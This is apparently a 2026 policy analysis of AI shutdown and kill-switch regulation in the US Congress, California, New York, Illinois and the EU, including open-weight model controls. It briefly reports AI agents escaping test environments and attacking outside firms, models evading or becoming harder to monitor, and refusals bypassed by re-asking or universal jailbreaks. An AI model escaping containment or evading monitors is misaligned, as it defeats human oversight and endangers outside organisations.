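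The high threshold in Anthropic's draft isn't by itself a sign of self-dealing, because Obernolte and Trahan's bill had the same figures in July and Baker Botts says Anthropic borrowed language from recent California laws. Lawmakers should look more closely at how the draft differs from the FRONTIER Act. The draft's shorter list of causes and its requirement to go to a judge first would both make it harder to stop one of Anthropic's models. There are reasonable arguments for involving a judge first, but it is harder to see why a bill about catastrophes should leave out chemical weapons. Anthropic has circulated the draft privately, so outsiders can't check whether another clause covers chemical weapons.

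### Disabling one customer, one agent or the whole model

On October 15, Anthropic sent recommendations to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked a panel of experts for proposals on AI safety. The company again supported court orders against models that pose a serious risk. But it opposed requiring developers to build kill switches for entire models and said that disabling a problematic agent or cutting off a specific customer would be more effective, according to Reuters.

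The choice matters to every business that uses the model. If the government shut down the whole model to stop the hospital gang, insurers using it to process claims would lose it too. Closing the gang's accounts would affect nobody else, but this works only as long as the developer can identify the dangerous users and keep them out. If the gang kept returning under false names, the developer might have to block a whole type of request, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable. Other customers would keep the model, but the filter might block some of their legitimate security work.

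Both House bills allow these narrower measures. A FRONTIER order can apply to particular people or uses, or only while a specified safeguard is missing, but the Secretary doesn't have to try a narrow restriction first. The Kill Switch Act calls for action "proportionate" to the incident. When writing its rules under the Act, Homeland Security must also consider steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

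Cutting off a single customer can still affect many businesses if that customer is an agent builder. If someone at one of DXC's insurance customers misused Claude and Anthropic responded by closing DXC's account, every other business using Claude through DXC would also lose access. A narrower response would require DXC to identify the insurer responsible and disable its access.

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it focuses on the few companies developing the most powerful models rather than on startups (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office). That is true of its audits and reports, but an emergency order would affect any startup running on the restricted model. The Kill Switch Act could regulate a very large agent builder directly, because it covers companies that operate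 a system built on a covered model, offer that technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

A switch for the whole model would be most useful when the developer didn't know which agent was causing the trouble, or when many copies were misbehaving at once. Maintaining one shouldn't be hard for a developer that hosts its own model, since Anthropic took Fable offline within hours in June. The switch is less certain to work on a model that is evading its monitors.

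TechRepublic, in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), says the bill raises concerns about whether business customers could keep operating. Moving these customers to an earlier version would usually be the least disruptive way to withdraw a model completely, but it would be safe only if the earlier version couldn't do the same damage.

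## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bans would have applied without a licensing system or an official order to withdraw a model, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that violated them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and New York removed its ban in a deal with Governor Kathy Hochul. Both states and Illinois now have milder laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

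### A ban for developers to apply themselves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The ban would also have covered the developer's own use of the model, except to train it, test it or comply with the law.

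If a violation hurt someone or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop.

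A developer would have had difficulty knowing in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. SB 1047 listed factors for the court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. This list could have somewhat reassured a careful developer, but comparison with other companies is a weak test if the whole industry is careless.

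The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, included a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

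Under the RAISE Act, a developer would also have been responsible for harm that a criminal caused by misusing its model, but only if the developer's own actions were a substantial factor, it could reasonably have foreseen the misuse, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer that ignored a known flaw in its filters would therefore have been much more likely to be held responsible than one whose customer devised a new method of misuse.

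### Who answers for a model that someone else has altered?

An early version of SB 1047 counted a dangerous ability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Developers would therefore have had to consider how other people might fine-tune their models.

Wiener's bill set a threshold above which someone who altered a model became responsible for it. By July 2024 the threshold was an amount of computing power, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and the final bill added a minimum cost. The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

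The computing threshold was harder to reach than the $10 million cost threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the cost threshold would have mattered only once computing became about three times cheaper. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but it could only have adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation.

The original developer generally remained responsible for altered copies when the changes fell below the thresholds. The final wording seems to contain a mistake, because it made the developer responsible for a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy that someone had altered for $50,000.

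Some start-ups worried that they would become liable themselves. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that unless a company spent $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large computer cluster, the law "does not apply to you, at all", apart from some whistleblower protections. The bill's text supports his reading, and a company could also have spent any amount on prompts, tools and other scaffolding without becoming a developer, because only changes to the weights counted as fine-tuning.

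Start-ups had a better argument about SB 1047's effect on their suppliers. In June 2024 Y Combinator, an investor in Avallon, and more than 100 founders wrote to Wiener that people who misuse a model should answer for it, rather than its developer. Critics feared the bill would "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. A company that publishes model weights, such as Meta, would have had to consider the risk from copies it could no longer control, and might have stopped publishing weights. A start-up fine-tuning one of those models for $1 million would have had no duties under the bill, but it could have lost its base model.

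Changing the thresholds could not have removed this problem, because lower ones would have made more start-ups responsible for their own changes and higher ones would have left the original developer responsible for more of what other people did. The bill did limit the original developer's duties by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, and a shutdown switch only for copies the developer controlled.

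Another clause would have helped companies that rent a model by voiding any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access. A developer could not have required an insurer or an agent builder to pay the developer's penalties as a condition of using the API.

### Why both states gave up the ban

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He did not mention fine-tuning.

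Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believe AI developers need oversight, according to Courthouse News. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

Newsom's point about small models is a better argument for a broader bill than for no bill, since a law that misses some dangerous models can still cover others. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions are more consistent if he was mainly worried about how much harm a law would do when applied to the wrong company. Publishing a safety plan would be a fairly small burden for that company, but scaring it out of releasing a harmless model would hurt it and its customers much more. His veto message also warned about curtailing innovation.

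Hochul and the legislature removed the ban from New York's bill during negotiations, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul presented the amended law as building on California's. Because she could have vetoed the whole bill, its sponsors had good reason to accept a weaker one.

Opponents had also attacked the ban's vagueness. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what an "unreasonable risk" was. But the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. Judges routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, though they usually have similar accidents to compare.

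### What the laws require instead

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report left out the bill's shutdown requirement and argued for transparency and outside evaluation. The California Governor's Office (2026) credits the report with helping lead to SB 53, which Newsom signed that September and other states have since copied.

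The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the state laws with a draft federal one in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and finds that they have much in common. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The laws differ more in their deadlines, audits and fines.

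| Measure | Bans risky releases | Deadline to report a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Yes | 72 hours | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, California | No | 15 days | None | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | No | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
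| SB 315, Illinois | No | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It no longer allows the attorney general to seek an injunction under the act, but it lets the state fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework (New York State Senate, 2026). If a developer promises in its framework to hold back models above a certain level of danger, breaking that promise could be illegal. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

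New York also requires a large developer to file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The law gives officials no explicit power to reject a filing because the model is dangerous, so the requirement is only a little like licensing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

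Illinois went furthest of the three states by requiring an annual outside audit of whether developers have complied with its law, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. California had considered audits, and an earlier draft of its SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

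The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, compared it to how governments handled cars, electricity and air travel, by "building safeguards" rather than banning the technology. Air travel is an awkward example because the FAA approves new aircraft, and the Illinois law has no approval requirement.

These laws ask little of most agent builders. New York's fines for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules apply only to frontier developers above the revenue threshold, so Avallon has nothing to fear from them. DXC is big enough to pass that threshold, but it would also have to count as having trained a frontier model. The act seems to require a developer to have used more than 10^26 operations itself. However, it also counts the original training run when adding up the computing behind a fine-tuned model, and it has no separate fine-tuning threshold like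 SB 1047's to settle the question. (The European Union has since set a threshold of its own for modified models.)

### California returns to the shutdown switch

In September 2026, Newsom ordered a new panel to propose stronger rules, including a possible "kill switch", two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that he was considering a run for president. By then, AI agents had also broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, which gave him new evidence for stronger rules.

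The four-person panel published its recommendations on November 18. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the state would have had to go to court if they refused to do so.

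The panel also wants California to cut its deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to license auditors. It suggests officials might assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them.

Anthropic, which had opposed kill switches for whole models in its October letter to Newsom, called the report's treatment of independent evaluation encouraging. Its spokesman, Tino Cuéllar, had co-led Newsom's 2025 expert group before joining the company. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators could introduce bills from December 7.

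On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law over the Hugging Face breach. He claims that OpenAI's careless testing broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, a long-established legal claim about conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

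If Bonta wins, California will have held a developer responsible for a dangerous model without SB 1047's ban. The ban might not have helped him, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation" and the breach happened during a test. He would have had to argue that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable, which is much the same argument he is making now.

### Would Congress override the state laws?

Developers would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' rules are similar enough to have become a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. The patchwork complaint would be stronger if California adopted a shutdown power that other states didn't have.

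In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to override these laws, this time in a defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* from the California Attorney General's Office.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, was narrower. For three years it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but left states free to regulate how companies offer and use them. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft would have affected SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. A state could have argued that the draft still allowed a ban on releasing dangerous models, because releasing a model is a way of offering it. The draft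 might therefore have overridden these milder laws while allowing a much stricter one, though the line between development and release is hard to draw.

Trahan's planned rewrite of their later FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Newsom similarly asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

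It may be unclear whether the federal or state law is weaker. The June draft required an outside audit every six months, twice as often as Illinois does, but gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while Illinois and New York give them 72 hours. If Congress kept those figures, a court might have to compare the laws rule by rule, and a developer could end up following the federal schedule for audits and the state deadline for incidents. That would mean more legal work for the developer but would hardly affect companies that rent its models.

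States may act before Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. Wiener won a seat in the US House in the same elections and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

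## The European Union's power to take a model off the market

The European Union already has much of the shutdown power that California's panel proposed in November. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the European Commission (the EU's executive body) to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU's 27 countries. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. By early December, it had publicly confirmed using only the mildest of its formal powers, asking developers for information.

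### What a developer has to do

The Act calls developers "providers". Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties to document certain information for regulators or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content, according to the Commission's summary quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

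Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market (definition included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*). It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a provider can argue that its model should be left out.

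According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these providers have to test their models for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, while testing under President Trump's June order covers only hacking ability.

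A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply or approval. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would require it to get approval before release.

Many providers have also signed a code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety chapter, they promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment resembles the bans that California and New York abandoned, except that it is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed, so it has to show its compliance another way.

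### From a question to a recall

The Commission normally starts by asking for information. Article 91 lets it request the documents the Act requires and anything else it needs to check whether a provider is complying. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

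Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, while recalling it also means getting it back from customers. The two differ little for a hosted model, because the provider would switch off access in Europe in either case.

The Commission doesn't have to try these measures in order of severity. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, although every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect a recall to be proportionate, so the Commission would take a legal risk by requesting one without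 evaluating the model. In an emergency, though, it might not have to finish a full evaluation first.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. The provider can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In most cases, a developer would probably promise a new filter or better security long before it faced a recall.

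Article 93 describes these measures as requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation or gives a misleading answer to a request for information.

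Providers have more protection under these rules than Anthropic had in June. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights in the EU's rules on market surveillance of products. Before taking a measure, the Commission must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. It must also state the exact grounds for the measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

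The provider can also challenge the measure in the EU's courts. Suing doesn't suspend the measure, so a provider that wanted its model back on the market quickly would have to ask for a temporary order. A company that builds on the model has no comparable right to a hearing, even though its product might stop working.

A European restriction would also be easier to obey than the June order, because it wouldn't depend on each user's nationality. The Commission's powers apply to the EU market, so a developer could block European accounts and leave the model running elsewhere.

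### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, the AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It asked more than 30 other companies, which hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks, about transparency and copyright. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Chinese developers can ignore Washington's voluntary review, but they have to follow the AI Act to offer their models in Europe.

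In September, after more reports of OpenAI's agents misbehaving, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". According to Cornelißen, he added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

The Commission then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes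 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, as saying that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on November 24.

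In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". KultureGeek noted that the Commission had not penalised either company. There was no public sign that the Commission had ordered anyone to restrict a model.

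Any case against the two companies may depend on whether the Act covers their tests. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

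The Commission has a stronger argument about models that were already on sale in Europe, because their providers had continuing duties. The exclusion would be a much better defence for the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Taking a released model off the market would do little to prevent another accident of this kind, since customers weren't the ones using it. Requiring providers to contain their tests properly would address the problem better.

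The Commission also needs people who can evaluate frontier models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 10, according to Cornelißen. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several advocacy groups warn that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and to be ready to use all its powers, including removing a model from the market.

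Politics may also hold the Commission back. In July, when it fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Recalling a leading American model would be much more provocative. But Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape it for years, and four months have already passed.

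### Duties and rights of agent builders

A provider must give companies that build on its model documentation of what the model can do and where its limits are, so that they can meet their own obligations. The provider can leave out trade secrets. A builder that suspects a provider of breaking the rules can report the provider to the AI Office through a channel that opened this summer. The documentation duty doesn't include warning customers before a model becomes unavailable, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require.

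A builder that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the builder can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the suggested threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

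For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would have to document its own training data but not the original developer's. The Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold at first. The threshold is based on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

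Some builders have separate duties because of what their agents do. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and assessing risks or setting prices for life and health insurance. A company that sells a system for one of these uses has to manage the system's risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and check that the system complies with the Act before selling it.

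The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. They now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Help Net Security. From December 2, 2027, some customers will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. These customers include public bodies, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover.

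### Two firms in Berlin

A small Berlin firm might have an agent that answers calls about damaged homes and prepares insurance claims. The firm uses Claude through Anthropic's API and has written only the scaffold. Anthropic has to answer the AI Office's questions because it is the model's provider, while the firm has to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine.

Preparing claims for home insurance isn't on the high-risk list. If the firm also sold an agent that set the price of health insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system without altering Claude.

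The Commission's enforcement could still affect this firm by making Claude unavailable. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk from outages and price changes. Even a milder restriction could deny European customers certain versions or features.

Another Berlin firm downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and runs it on its own servers. The developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the firm trains it further on 100 million tokens of old claims. Training a model of a given size takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. To cross the one-third threshold, the firm would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many as it did. The firm hasn't become the model's provider, and the same duties apply to its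 agent as to the one that runs on Claude.

The second firm might get less information about its model, because providers of open-source models without systemic risk who meet certain conditions don't have to give builders the usual documentation. But an order to the original developer wouldn't automatically switch off the firm's copy.

The firm also has to check whether the developer allows European companies to use the model. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for example, don't license the model to companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly bars a model from the EU and a firm builds it into a product there anyway, the firm counts as the model's provider. A small company could then have to document a model it neither trained nor fine-tuned.

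### Models that came late to Europe

Some models have reached Europe weeks or months after launching elsewhere. When European law caused the delay, it was usually data protection law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after a wide release elsewhere, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy.

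In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about the rules on using Europeans' data for training. No authority had banned the models, so withholding them was a business decision, though legal risk was a large part of it.

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. It released Sora there less than three months later and didn't name a law as the reason for the delay. The AI Act alone is unlikely to explain it, because Britain and Switzerland aren't in the EU.

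The best-known gaps in European access to AI models in 2026 involved Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and had nothing to do with European law. It is difficult to tell how many other models are unavailable in Europe. The Commission declined in September to discuss which versions were available in the EU, according to etailment.

The Commission responded mildly to the June order. Regnier said it was examining the practical consequences for European users and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. He also said the shutdown showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on. The AI Act didn't help because it lets the Commission take a model off the European market but not require an American company to supply one.

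European researchers disagreed about what to do, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could build models to compete with Mythos or Fable. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone would have done little in June, because Anthropic couldn't have honoured it without defying the US government, so his plan depends heavily on the threats.

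Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted European countries to invest jointly in their own models, as they once did in the aircraft maker Airbus. This would reduce Europe's dependence on Washington, but it would take years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that the French developer Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the large data centres and power supply that a new competitor would need.

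## Controls on models whose weights are published

Officials can't switch off a copy of a model on somebody else's computer, which makes open-weight models attractive to agent builders and the hardest models for a government to restrict. For example, a European company that was already running a downloaded model in June could have kept using it when the Commerce Department's order took Fable offline.

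### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that this loss of control is permanent. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

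Some leading open models do little to block dangerous requests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

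Safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai got past those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But Google and xAI can fix their models, which Z.ai can't do for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### What builders get in return

An agent builder that runs an open model on its own servers can also keep customers' files there. It can train the model further for its own work, and the model's developer can't change or discontinue the builder's copy. The leading open models are also good enough for serious use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

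Open models are usually cheaper as well. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Small companies may get less independence than this suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require at least eighteen 80-gigabyte AI chips. A start-up the size of Avallon would probably rent the model from a hosting company, which could stop offering it. Kimi K3's licence also requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Still, a builder could keep its own copy of an open model in reserve, or look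 for another host if its current one dropped the model, options that Fable's customers did not have.

### Washington decides to wait

In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study the risks of publishing weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in July 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor open models and stay ready to act if the evidence changed. It also wanted officials to consider how much danger publishing weights adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other tools, such as search engines.

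The department's January 2025 "AI diffusion rule" controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The weight controls applied only to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* reported that a draft of the rule said the next generation of models, at that scale, would make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

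The final rule exempted published weights, which makes practical sense because an export licence can't keep a file from China if anyone can download it. But the exemption also let a developer publish a dangerous model without a licence, even though sending it to one foreign customer required one. This loophole mattered less than it might seem, because few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence.

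Industry objected mainly to the rule's restrictions on chips. A technology trade group said the rule could fragment global supply chains, and an Nvidia executive said it would do nothing for American security. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. That left the Commerce Department with no published rule on model weights to apply when it wanted to restrict Fable a year later, so it sent Anthropic a private letter.

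### How far behind are the open models?

The case for waiting was strongest when open models were too weak to do much harm. Since then, researchers have tried to measure how many months open models trail the best closed ones.

Open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch AI counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score increases the gap to six months.

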